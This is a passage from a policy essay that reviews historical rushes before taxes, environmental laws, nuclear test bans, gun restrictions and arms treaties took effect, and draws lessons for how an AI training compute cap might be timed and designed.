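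The British evidence is clearer because the dip is visible and the same taxpayers later shifted income in the opposite direction. In April 2009 the government announced that the tax rate on income above £150,000 would rise from 40% to 50% a year later. According to *The additional rate of income tax*, a note from the OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster, people with high incomes moved at least £16 billion into the last year of the old rate. This cost the government about £1 billion. Some of these taxpayers controlled their own companies and could pay themselves a dividend early.

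The OBR's *The impact of forestalling on income tax receipts* describes a two-year dip in income tax receipts. In 2012 the UK government announced that the top rate of income tax would fall to 45% in April 2013, so high earners delayed income until after the cut.

Shifting on this scale misled people judging the policy. The March 2010 Budget estimate made no allowance for it. Officials later reduced their estimate of what the 50% rate would raise in 2012–13 from £2.6 billion to £0.6 billion, and OBR's *Effect of the additional rate of income tax on receipts* warns that the rush made even the underlying analysis very uncertain. In 2016 the Chancellor, George Osborne, pointed to an £8 billion increase in revenue from taxpayers on the additional rate after it was cut to 45%. Full Fact's *Did cutting the 50p rate of tax raise £8 billion?* explains that people had delayed income until after the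 cut, which made revenue artificially low the year before and artificially high the year after.

Ordinary shoppers hurry too, even when they have little to gain. Japan raised its consumption tax from 3% to 5% in April 1997. In *The Intertemporal Substitution and Income Effects of a VAT Rate Increase*, Cashin and Unayama use monthly household records to estimate that the average household spent ¥30,231 (about $250 at the time) more in the quarter before the rise than it would have if the tax had stayed the same. Buying that much early saved a household only about ¥600 in tax.

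About three-quarters of the shift was in durable or storable goods. A family can buy a refrigerator or a year's supply of detergent in March to use from April on, but it can't do that with a haircut. After accounting for the shift, Cashin and Unayama found no effect on household spending once the tax rose.

### Coal and oil before climate and pollution laws

The tax studies mostly concern people who could easily change a date. Fuel markets are a harder test of whether people hurry, because producers have to extract the extra fuel and someone else has to burn it.

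The US Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, became law on 15 November 1990. Its first phase began on 1 January 1995 and covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units. Sinn's argument implies that in the four years between those dates, mine owners would sell more coal, especially high-sulphur coal, which would be harder to sell later. Prices would fall, and power stations would burn more coal and dirtier coal.

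Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested each of these predictions with records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. The price of coal for immediate delivery averaged 9% less in 1990–1992 than in the previous three years, and the discount on high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. The overall price drop has no comparison group, so something else might have caused it, but the larger discount on high-sulphur coal is what one would expect if owners anticipated the law.

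Coal purchases did not generally change with the price. Di Maria and colleagues compared first-phase power stations, which faced the new limit, with others in the same states that earlier rules already restricted. On average, the first-phase stations did not increase their purchases relative to the others. The exceptions were stations that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price instead of one fixed by contract. They bought roughly 14 to 17% more than other first-phase stations, relative to what one would otherwise have expected. Stations that needed extra coal for some other reason might also have bought it on the spot market, which would make the effect look larger than it was. But the result was similar when the researchers classified stations by their purchases over the whole period.

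In 1991 the stations were already shifting their spot purchases towards cleaner, lower-sulphur coal, probably to try out ways to comply. The shift was stronger in states where regulators had to approve a station's compliance plan in advance. A developer expecting a compute cap might similarly start learning to get more out of smaller runs, which would partly offset the rush.

Di Maria and colleagues suggest several reasons why cheap coal didn't lead to a surge. Most of the stations were almost always running near full capacity already. Their coal contracts lasted about ten years on average, so few managers could take advantage of a lower spot price. It also made no sense to expand an old power station for four years of cheap fuel.

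Two other studies found that a bill can affect a fuel market even if it never passes and was never likely to. Both examined the Waxman-Markey bill, a plan for a US market in emission permits that the House of Representatives passed in 2009 and the Senate abandoned in 2010. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) found that the price of coal for future delivery rose unusually when the Senate effort collapsed, which suggests that fear of the bill had been holding the price down. The effect appears to have come mainly through stockpiles. Stored coal is worth less if a law may soon make it expensive to burn, so owners had a reason to use it up. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, about 0.2% of a year's US emissions from energy.

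Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, studied oil and measured expectations more directly. From May 2009 to December 2010, people could trade a contract that paid $1 if the United States set up an emissions market by the end of 2010. The contract's price in cents was a rough estimate of the percentage chance that a bill would pass, and it never exceeded 57. Norman and Schlenker compared the price's daily movements with those of oil futures, which are contracts for delivery between one month and two years ahead, and allowed for changes in the stock market.

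Moving from no chance of a bill to certainty would have lowered oil futures by an estimated 3.44%. On the 26 days when the contract moved by at least five cents, the implied drop was 7.08%. Those contract moves mostly followed political events that senators had scheduled in advance, so the price of oil is unlikely to have caused them. Copper and aluminium prices normally follow the economy much as oil does, but they did not react significantly, which is evidence against traders simply expecting slower growth. US oil inventories also fell along with prices, although cheaper oil normally encourages owners to store more.

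Norman and Schlenker conclude that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2%, having estimated 2 to 4% in an earlier version. The evidence for this increase is weaker than the evidence for the fall in price. Multiplying the 3.44% fall in price by 0.59, the responsiveness of demand in the paper's illustrative model, gives about 2%. But drivers and airlines cannot change their habits or vehicles quickly, and most estimates of their response over a few months are much smaller. The immediate rise in consumption could therefore have been well below 2%.

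Norman and Schlenker also criticise Lemoine for relying on a single date, Monday 26 April 2010. The bill's effect on that date is hard to isolate because the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding then, and the contract on the bill had fallen by five cents on each of the two previous days and rose by almost five on the Monday. Still, coal futures barely trade at weekends, so Monday's price could reflect the news from all three days.

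The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Traders can change a futures price within minutes of news, while a power station can burn more coal only if it has spare capacity. The Acid Rain study found the same difference between price and quantity responses within one market. Oil owners also have more reason to hurry than coal owners. Norman and Schlenker put the cost of extracting most Saudi oil at under $10 a barrel, against a price of $60 to $80, so an owner who fails to sell a barrel loses a large profit. US coal has a much smaller profit margin, and air-quality rules already restricted its use.

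Announcing a compute cap might raise the price of AI chips immediately without adding many training runs, if most chips were already in use. A government looking for a rush should therefore count training runs and treat chip prices only as an early warning.

### Timber and wildlife before protection

A landowner can sometimes escape a conservation rule permanently by acting before it applies. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the south-eastern United States. The Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging its habitat, which can leave them unable to sell their timber. An owner can keep the bird from ever moving in by cutting the pines while they are young.

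Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, looked for this behaviour in North Carolina. Restrictions began whenever a woodpecker arrived, so there was no single date for a before-and-after comparison. Lueck and Michael instead measured a forest's risk by its distance from known woodpecker colonies, as Adler (2008) explains in *Anti-Conservation Incentives*. In the 1980s, owners cut trees at a younger age where restrictions were more likely. This evidence is weaker than a comparison based on a sudden change in the law, because owners near colonies may have cut early for other reasons, such as better access to sawmills.

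In a later analysis, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of this behaviour in the 1990s. This may be because the federal government began offering North Carolina landowners "safe harbour" agreements in 1995, which protected those who looked after habitat from extra restrictions. In national forests in the Pacific Northwest, the Act reduced logging instead of speeding it up. The officials who manage those forests do not own the timber, so they had no money of their own at stake. Some private owners still hurried, however. *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*, a law blog post, reports that the city of Boiling Spring Lakes issued 368 timber-cutting permits in less than a year, largely because owners feared rules protecting woodpeckers.

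Wildlife traders, in contrast, usually know that a ban is coming. Members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, vote on proposals to ban commercial trade in particular animals and plants. ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade* reports that a ban can take 240 to 420 days to come into effect, and that trade tends to rise in the meantime. The article describes *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (2007), in which Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues argue for managing trade early instead of imposing bans at the last minute.

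The research counted legal imports. Some of the extra trade may have come from existing stocks, so poachers and hunters may not have killed more animals during the gap. ENN reports that rhino horn prices in South Korea rose by 400% in the two years after CITES banned the trade, and that poaching of black rhinos increased. Horn bought before the ban would have become five times as valuable. This corresponds to V in the rush inequality, the value of having something that the ban stops others from obtaining. Unlike the owner of an exempt model, however, the horn trader would normally have to break the law to sell across a border.

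### What makes a large rush likely

The biggest rushes occurred where people could change the timing cheaply and the result kept its value.

| Activity | Cost of acting early | Does the result keep? | Was the date known? | Observed rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling US assets before 1987 | Very low | Yes | Yes | Realised gains nearly doubled |
| Moving UK income before April 2010 | Low | Yes | Yes | At least £16 billion |
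| Shopping in Japan before April 1997 | Low for most goods | Durables and stored goods | Yes | ¥30,231 per household |
| Burning more coal before 1995 | High, with stations near capacity | No, electricity is hard to store | Yes | None on average |
| Cutting timber near woodpeckers | Moderate, since young trees earn less | Yes | No | Younger harvests in the 1980s, little sign in the 1990s |
| Trading wildlife before a CITES ban | Depends on existing stocks | Often, as with horn | Yes | Legal trade tended to rise |

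A known date seems to matter least. With one, people know when to stop, and they may rush more in the final weeks, but Eisner cashed in his options before Congress had a bill, and North Carolina landowners cut their trees without any date. A treaty could therefore still cause a rush even if its ratification was repeatedly delayed. Developers might even start earlier to be safe, as long as they thought the cap likely enough.

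A trained model certainly keeps. Because a cap also slows down the competition, an exempt model resembles rhino horn more than electricity.

Training runs are much harder to retime than income. Eisner moved $200 million across a tax deadline in one transaction, whereas a developer needs months on tens of thousands of chips. If those chips are already busy, the developer has no spare capacity, like a power station already running at full output. Commitments to customers may also limit which chips it can use, much as long contracts constrained the coal buyers.

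The coal comparison could still understate the rush, because the reward for hurrying was modest. Power stations stood to save about 9% on spot coal, and a British taxpayer kept an extra 10 pence in the pound. A developer might gain an exempt model worth billions, which could justify taking chips from customers or paying a premium for new ones. If the cap grandfathered models generously, the number of usable chips would therefore probably limit the rush more than developers' willingness to hurry.

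An average response could also be misleading because so few companies can train at this scale. The flexible minority hardly affected the total across hundreds of power stations, but with a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, one developer with spare chips could account for the whole surge.

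## Nuclear tests before test bans

Nuclear weapons tests resemble large training runs more closely than share sales or coal purchases do. Only a few governments can carry out nuclear tests, each large test takes months to prepare, and the result outlasts a ban because a country can keep deploying a warhead it has already tested. At least three times, governments could foresee a limit on testing and still had time to test before it took effect.

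### The rush of 1958

On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to begin test-ban talks on 31 October and would stop testing for a year from that date. The American weapons laboratories had 70 days until the pause, but they had seen a limit coming for months. The Soviet Union had finished a long series of tests in March, and on 31 March it announced that it was suspending testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. A large American series, Hardtack, began in the Pacific less than a month later.

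*Battlefield of the Cold War* (Fehner and Gosling, 2006), an official history from the US Department of Energy, traces how the American plans grew. By November 1957, planners had cut the Hardtack series to 22 tests on Eisenhower's orders. The laboratories and the military then realised that this might be their last chance to test, and the series ended with 35. Plans for a second series in Nevada in autumn 1958, later named Hardtack II, grew even faster.

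| Hardtack II | Weapons tests | Safety tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of 12 June 1958 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Plan of 28 August, six days after the announcement | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Carried out, 12 September to 30 October | 19 | 18 | 37 |

The safety tests checked whether an accident that set off a weapon's conventional explosive could also cause a nuclear explosion.

More than half of the 37 tests were therefore additions to a plan that was only weeks old. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the tests, went back to Eisenhower five times to extend the list, and got the final changes approved two days before the deadline. Few other rushes have such a good baseline, but it is imperfect because the August plan already reflected the expected ban, and some of the additions might have taken place in 1959 anyway.

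The extra tests were mostly small. Eleven of the 19 weapons tests had yields below one kiloton, the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and only one, the 22-kiloton Blanca, exceeded six. As time and suitable sites ran short, the testers put some devices in small surface buildings under mounds of dirt. Seventy days was enough time to add many tests, but probably not many large ones. A compute cap applies only to large runs, so the same notice would allow a much smaller rush.

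Britain exploded five devices in 1958, four of them between 22 August and 23 September. It had objected to a test ban, but Fehner and Gosling write that Congress largely removed the objection on 30 June by allowing the United States to share weapons parts and nuclear material with Britain. A country that can get what it needs from an ally has less reason to insist on more time for its own tests.

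The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September. It carried out about 35 tests that year, more than half of them after resuming. Two tests, on 1 and 3 November, came after the American deadline. Eisenhower objected but kept to the moratorium.

### What the hurry achieved

The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, told Eisenhower in August that the Pacific tests had improved American weapons "by a factor two to five". The gain from the Nevada series is harder to measure, but part of it was in safety. According to Fehner and Gosling, designers concluded from the results that four types of weapon in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. The military halted production in several cases and restricted how its personnel handled the weapons. If the tests had stopped on 22 August, designers might have taken longer to discover those faults.

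Research on the safety of nuclear weapons continued during the test moratorium. In early 1960 the Los Alamos laboratory began a series of 35 experiments with so little nuclear material that most released less energy than a thousandth of a pound of explosive. Eisenhower had decided that these were not weapons tests. A compute cap would similarly leave room for safety research on small models, though some dangers may appear only in large ones.

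The effect on diplomacy was mixed. The rush made the moratorium easier for the laboratories to accept, because their staff were exhausted and had enough data to keep them busy for at least a year or two. But the underground tests also showed that the monitoring system Western and Soviet experts had agreed on that summer would be inadequate. The Americans made the negotiations more difficult when they tried to reopen the question, although the Soviet demand for a veto over inspections was an obstacle in any case. It was arguably better to discover the weakness before signing a treaty than afterwards.

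The moratorium lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. It then carried out about 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days, with a combined yield greater than that of all previous test series by every country. The surge after the pause was therefore far larger in explosive force than the one before it, which supports the earlier concern about caps that end suddenly.

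### Fallout from Hardtack II

Some of the radioactive debris from Nevada reached Los Angeles. Dunning (1959), in *Fallout from Nuclear Tests at the Nevada Test Site*, compiled the measurements for a congressional hearing. Before the fallout arrived, the air contained 1 to 2 picocuries of radioactivity per cubic metre. The level reached 700 on 30 October, fell to 38 on 1 November, then rose to 370 on 3 November after air that had drifted out to sea returned to the city. Dunning attributes the peaks mainly to the tests of 29 October.

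The resulting doses were small. Dunning estimates that residents' lungs received a few millirems in the worst week, compared with roughly 25 from natural radioactivity in the air. The external dose was at most a few tenths of a milliroentgen, about what people receive from their surroundings in a day or two.

Dunning worked for the AEC, which had an interest in reassuring people, but the readings came from the University of California and local agencies. The city health department's readings were higher than the university's. For filters removed on 30 October and measured a day later, the department recorded 920 picocuries per cubic metre and the university recorded 400. Even if Dunning's estimates were doubled, the dose from fallout would still be lower than the natural dose.

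The public reaction was out of proportion to the dose. TIME's *National Affairs* describes alarming headlines and jammed switchboards. An AEC commissioner assured the mayor, Norris Poulson, that the level was harmless and the series almost over. When Poulson learned that the AEC hoped to fire one more shot, he protested, "We don't like to be talked to like children!" TIME reported that the city's reading might have been the highest ever recorded in the continental United States outside the test grounds. According to Dunning, the highest was in St. George, Utah, where fallout in May 1953 delivered an estimated 230 millirems to the lungs.

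For places closer to the test site, Dunning lists an estimated dose from Hardtack II of 0.8 roentgens at one Nevada ranch and no more than about 0.15 anywhere else. The less hurried 1957 series had delivered up to 6.6 roentgens. Hardtack II's smaller yields and the efforts to contain its explosions probably account for much of the difference.

But containment often failed. Most of the underground tests leaked some radioactivity, and Blanca burst through the side of a mesa. Neptune, a safety test, was expected to yield about 10 tons at most but yielded 115. Its tunnel ended only 100 feet from the slope, and the explosion left a crater. These failures can't all be blamed on the deadline, because underground testing was new, and the AEC had carried out its first large contained test, Rainier, only in September 1957.

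Officials also put safety ahead of the deadline at least once. On 31 October the last device, Adam, hung from a balloon all day and into the evening while they waited for better weather, because its shock wave might have damaged Las Vegas. They cancelled the test at midnight, even though they might never have had another chance to do it. A single series cannot show whether haste generally makes accidents more likely.

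### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a compute cap. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 3 July 1974 and promised not to test any nuclear weapon above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. The treaty limited the yield of each test, much as a FLOP limit would cap the compute used in each training run. The limit was below the yields both countries had recently tested, and they had almost 21 months' notice before it took effect. Because the treaty restricted only tests, both countries could keep the larger warheads they had already developed, just as developers could keep their existing models under a cap with generous grandfathering.

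In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls that the negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank. The Soviet military had wanted a quota instead, with one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The Soviet delegates decided that a quota would require stricter monitoring than their government would accept.

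An American official later told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted a limit of 600 kilotons. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, settled on 200, and President Nixon then proposed 150 at the summit. Timerbaev was not in the room and can't vouch for the story. If it is right, neither country's laboratories could have known before the summit exactly which tests the treaty would forbid. Negotiators of a compute cap could likewise leave the FLOP figure until the last day, so developers would not know how large a run had to be to benefit from an exemption. But the American and Soviet governments gave up most of this advantage by allowing 21 months before the limit applied.

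| Large underground tests | 1969–1973 | 3 July 1974 to 30 March 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7, or 1.4 a year | About 12, or 7 a year |
| Soviet Union | 18, or 3.6 a year | About 5, or 3 a year |

The figures for 1969–1973 are Timerbaev's and cover tests above 150 kilotons. The American figure for those years comes from press reports. The later American figure counts tests with officially announced yields above 200 kilotons, so it could miss some between 150 and 200 kilotons. The later Soviet figure is based on seismic records from Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic site of the largest Soviet tests, and omits any large tests elsewhere.

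Even with these uncertainties, the American increase is striking, with about five times as many large tests per year as before. None of the dozen took place before May 1975, ten months after the signing, and more than half took place in the first three months of 1976. Laboratories need months to drill the deep hole for a large test, which may explain the slow start. The timing suggests that a gap of six months between signing and the limit taking effect would have prevented most of the rush. However, the treaty may not have caused every test, since the laboratories may have already planned some of them, and the available baseline is weaker than the one for Hardtack II.

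The Soviet Union doesn't appear to have hurried. According to Timerbaev, both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s, so they had much less need for very large tests. This explanation fits the Soviet figures better than the American ones.

The difference may be because the Americans were behind in high-yield warheads. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes critics' fear that the treaty would freeze a large Soviet advantage in these weapons. If American officials shared this fear in 1974, they had more to gain from testing in the remaining months. This would match the earlier argument that, under a low compute cap, companies just behind the leaders could have the strongest reason to rush. The tests of 1975 and 1976 probably helped the United States develop the new warheads it later deployed with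 yields well above 150 kilotons.

The rush does not seem to have damaged the agreement. According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, each country said in 1976 that it would observe the limit until ratification. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, so the two governments treated the limit as binding for more than 14 years before it legally was. Because the treaty named a calendar date, neither country could use the delay in ratification as an excuse for more large tests. A compute cap could also name a calendar date, so that delays in ratification would not excuse more large training runs.

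The difficulty of measuring compliance, unlike the rush to test, caused lasting arguments. Critics of the treaty claimed that estimates of Soviet yields could be wrong by a factor of two, so a legal test of 150 kilotons might look like an illegal one of 300. Inspectors who had to estimate a training run's compute from a data centre's power use could face a similar problem.

The governments also used the gap to close a loophole. The Soviet Union was still setting off nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as creating underground stores for gas, and a government could disguise a weapons test as one of these. The 1974 treaty left civilian explosions to a separate agreement, which the governments negotiated from October 1974 to May 1976. It applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each explosion, but allowed several to be set off together, with a total yield of up to 1.5 megatons, if the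 other country could check that none exceeded the limit. A compute cap that exempted scientific or medical models would need comparable rules to stop developers from relabelling or splitting up their training runs.

*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper, explains that the government had postponed ratification because the first treaty was incomplete without the second. But this does not justify the 21-month gap, since the weapons limit took effect about two months before the governments signed the second treaty. The governments could have applied the limit much earlier and kept negotiating.

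### The last French and Chinese tests

The surge before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 was small. France had suspended testing in 1992. In June 1995, while the treaty was still being negotiated, President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of eight tests, to end by May 1996, after which France would sign. France stopped early, after carrying out six tests between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996. It had done six tests a year in 1990 and 1991, so the final series was more like resuming its old programme than accelerating it.

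France wanted to confirm the design of a new warhead and collect data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. In response to the tests, rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport, consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, and the UN General Assembly called for an end to testing. A developer that openly rushed to train a model before a cap might face similar anger, but it could train in secret more easily than France could hide an explosion.

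France's 1995–96 nuclear test series did not prevent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and may have helped to secure French support for it. In August 1995, before the first test, France backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. It signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it in 1998.

China did not noticeably speed up its testing before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It carried out two tests a year from 1994 to 1996, compared with zero to two a year earlier in the decade. In June 1996 it announced that it would stop after one more test. It carried out that test on 29 July, began a moratorium the next day and signed the treaty in September. The last tests probably helped it develop smaller warheads for new missiles, but China might have carried out so few tests on much the same schedule without a treaty. Neither China nor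 the United States, which had stopped testing in 1992, has ratified the treaty, and it is hard to blame a last-minute rush of tests for that.

France and China agreed to stop testing once they had completed the tests they considered necessary, as the Soviet Union had done in March 1958 and the United States that August. A government negotiating a compute cap might likewise hold out for a starting date just after its leading company expected to finish a large run. France limited its final series to a number of tests announced in advance, which suggests a compromise. Two governments could each name a few last runs and forbid all others immediately, which would leave developers no reason to start new ones.

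## Guns made and tanks moved before limits took effect

Countries that hurried their nuclear tests mainly gained knowledge. Before other limits, people have hurried to stockpile or move physical goods. American gun makers made more of the guns that a 1994 ban would cover, because those made before it took effect would be exempt. The Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons outside the area covered by a 1990 treaty before signing it. Developers expecting a compute cap could likewise try to stockpile or move finished models or the chips that train them.

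### The American assault weapons ban

The ban became law and took effect on 13 September 1994. For ten years it prohibited making, selling or possessing certain semi-automatic guns with military features, known as assault weapons. It also covered most magazines (the containers that feed cartridges into a gun) that held more than ten rounds. People could keep and sell any gun or magazine made before that date.

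The 1994 assault weapons ban took effect on enactment, but Congress had already debated it in public, and dealers and collectors bet that exempt guns would become valuable. Roth and Koper (1999), in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, estimated that output of five groups of assault weapons and their legal substitutes averaged 91,000 a year from 1989 to 1993 and reached about 204,000 in 1994. Output of two brands of cheap pistol that the ban did not cover fell by about 35% over the same period. Imports of some assault rifles had also surged before a 1989 federal import ban.

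The gun market was already growing in the early 1990s, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, compared assault weapon production with total American gun production. Their post-ban assault weapon figures include the modified versions that manufacturers could still legally make.

| Change in output | 1990–91 to 1993–94 | 1993–94 to 1996–97 | 1996–97 to 1999–2000 |
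|---|---|---|---|
| Assault pistols | +69% | −80% | −35% |
| All handguns | +47% | −47% | −10% |
| Assault rifles | +81% | −51% | +156% |
| All rifles | +22% | +8% | +18% |

The ban's effect on production is clearer for the rifles than for assault pistols. Output of all handguns also rose and fell sharply, probably because of changing crime rates and a separate background-check law, so the ban explains only part of the swing in assault pistols.

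The bet on higher prices failed. According to Roth and Koper, the price of AR-15 rifles, a civilian version of an army rifle, at least doubled in the year before the ban, then fell back to about its 1992 level. Koper and colleagues found that assault rifle prices rose by nearly a third between 1993 and 1995. Their figure is smaller because they used annual averages, which smooth out a short peak. In both studies the rise had disappeared by 1996. Manufacturers had made too many guns and were also selling legal substitutes.

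Similarly, in the earlier example, an exempt model is worth less if every company has one. But the gun makers had already sold their guns when prices fell, so dealers and collectors took the loss. A developer that keeps its own model would take the loss itself, so it has more reason to consider how many rivals are also rushing to train before the cap.

### How exempt guns and magazines delayed the effect

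Most of the exempt guns would have existed without the rush. Americans already owned at least 1.5 million assault weapons in 1994, and the extra 113,000 or so that factories made that year increased the total by about 7.5%. Under a low compute cap, most exempt models would likewise exist without a rush, since dozens already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

The stock of exempt magazines was much larger, at about 25 million, and it kept growing. Importers legally brought in another 4.7 million from 1995 to 2000, because the exemption covered any magazine made before the ban, even if it was abroad when the ban began. A compute cap with a similar exemption would let companies bring in models trained before the cap from abroad for years.

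Koper and colleagues studied guns that police had recovered in several cities. The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72%, depending on the city, but these guns had accounted for only about 2% of gun crimes in most earlier studies. Large magazines had featured in 14 to 26% of gun crimes, and criminals went on using them at least as often through the late 1990s. Koper and colleagues therefore could not credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence. They blamed the huge exempt stock and expected the full effect to take several more years, but the ban expired before then, on 13 September 2004 (Congressional Research Service, *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, 2004).

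A temporary pause on training could end the same way, with exempt models still in wide use when it expires. The pause would at least have prevented larger models in the meantime, whereas gun owners could buy close substitutes throughout the ban. Manufacturers could often make a banned gun legal just by removing a part such as a bayonet mount. One of them, Intratec, named its modified pistol the AB-10, for "after ban". Congress had considered banning substantial substitutes but dropped the idea to win votes. It also dropped a plan to register later sales of exempt guns, although machine guns already had a federal registry, and since 1986 private owners could legally hold only the machine guns listed in it.

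The exempt guns probably did less harm at first because many were in storage. Police requests to trace assault weapons fell by 20% from 1994 to 1995, compared with 11% for all guns, and Roth and Koper suggest that dealers and collectors were holding much of the exempt stock. But an AI developer would have no reason to hold back its exempt model, because it would want to earn back the training cost before better algorithms let rivals catch up.

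### Canada's handgun freeze

On 30 May 2022 the Canadian government announced it would stop most individuals from buying, selling or importing handguns. Existing owners could keep theirs, whereas owners of the rifles Canada banned in 2020 have only a temporary amnesty. The government first laid the draft rules before Parliament for at least 30 sitting days, according to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Made Under the Firearms Act* (2022). The freeze took effect on 21 October, 144 days after the announcement.

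Buyers reacted at once. TheGunBlog.ca, a gun owners' website, obtained police figures showing that individuals applied for 89,575 handgun transfers between 30 May and 19 July. That was 1,756 a day, compared with 307 a day before the announcement. The government counts about 48,000 transfers to individuals in a normal year, or roughly 130 a day, so buying rose to between six and thirteen times the usual rate, depending on the baseline. Nearly a third of the applications were for a first handgun.

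The busiest day was 2 June, three days after the announcement. Buying slowed when shops ran out. Firstpost's *Sale of handgun soar in Canada after Justin Trudeau proposes freeze* (2022) describes a man in British Columbia who was struggling to find a handgun in stock that week. The supply of chips could limit a rush to train in the same way, although a developer that already owns chips doesn't need to find a seller.

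Most of the handguns that changed hands in the rush were already in Canada. Requests to register newly made or imported handguns increased only modestly, according to the Canada Gazette. Still, each sale from a shop put another handgun in private hands, which the freeze was supposed to prevent. The government stopped most imports on 19 August, eleven weeks after it announced the freeze. It had announced the import ban earlier that month, according to CKPGToday's *Canada’s interim import ban on handguns takes effect today* (2022). An import ban on 30 May would have prevented shops from restocking from abroad.

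The government kept the exact starting date quiet. The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights complained in *Handgun Freeze secretly implemented* (2022) that retailers learned the freeze had started from an 8:30 a.m. press conference, more than eight hours after it began. But buyers had known for almost five months that it was coming, so the surprise can't have prevented much buying. Officials also had to keep processing transfers that owners had requested in time. By late September they had received 246,058 requests, far more than they could handle.

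Owners of exempt guns in the United States could legally resell them, and dealers and collectors had stocked up hoping to profit. Canadian owners can't normally sell handguns to other individuals, and Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) confirm that this freeze is now in statute. Canadians still hurried to buy handguns, presumably to keep them. Banning the sale of exempt AI models would likewise remove one motive for a rush, but it would not discourage developers that planned to run the models themselves.

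### Soviet weapons beyond the Urals

On 19 November 1990, 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. For example, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks there (Los Angeles Times, 1990) and had to destroy or convert the excess. The treaty did not cover Soviet territory east of the Urals.

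The Soviet Union used that boundary. The holdings in the table come from a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website. The other figures are from the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991).

| Soviet weapons | West of the Urals, July 1988 | West of the Urals, November 1990 | Moved east, January 1989 to signature | Later pledged for destruction or conversion in the east |
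|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 16,400 | 6,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 15,900 | 1,500 |
| Artillery pieces | 42,400 | 13,828 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 57,300 | 14,500 |

Because its holdings had fallen by signature, the Soviet Union had far less to destroy. To meet its limit of 13,150 tanks, it would have had to eliminate about 28,400 of the tanks it had in 1988, but only about 7,500 of those it declared at signature. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) puts the required Soviet cuts at about 23,000 weapons of all kinds, compared with the roughly 100,000 that American officials had predicted a year earlier.

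Besides the treaty, the committee cites the Soviet Union's unilateral troop cuts and its agreements to withdraw from Eastern Europe as reasons for the transfers. The withdrawn equipment had to go somewhere, although the government could have scrapped more of it. By the Soviet figures, about 85% of the fall in holdings since 1988 had occurred by 1 August 1990, so the transfers were not mainly a last-minute rush. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, written just before the signing, suggested instead that they had taken place in the previous few months.

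Moving the weapons was legal because the duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention begins when a country signs a treaty, and no country had yet signed this one.

The Soviet Union also reassigned weapons that stayed in Europe. It transferred three army divisions to its naval infantry and coastal defence forces, then argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. These forces held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The Soviet Union also claimed that about 1,700 armoured vehicles belonging to its nuclear missile forces were internal security equipment. The number of sites open to routine inspection fell from about 1,500 to under 1,000, partly because many units no longer held any weapons limited by the treaty, according to another chapter of the Federation of American Scientists' history.

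### The settlement of June 1991

American officials at first suspected that the Soviet Union had left 20,000 to 40,000 weapons out of the data it presented the day before the signing. They had less reason to be surprised than they claimed, because the Soviet foreign minister had sent them detailed figures on the transfers in October. By January 1991, American intelligence had lowered its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000.

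The reassigned divisions caused the more serious dispute. The American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept his position "over my dead body!" The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that in February the White House refused to submit the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union complied. A month later, the newspaper's *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty* described the dispute as the main obstacle to finishing START, the nuclear weapons treaty.

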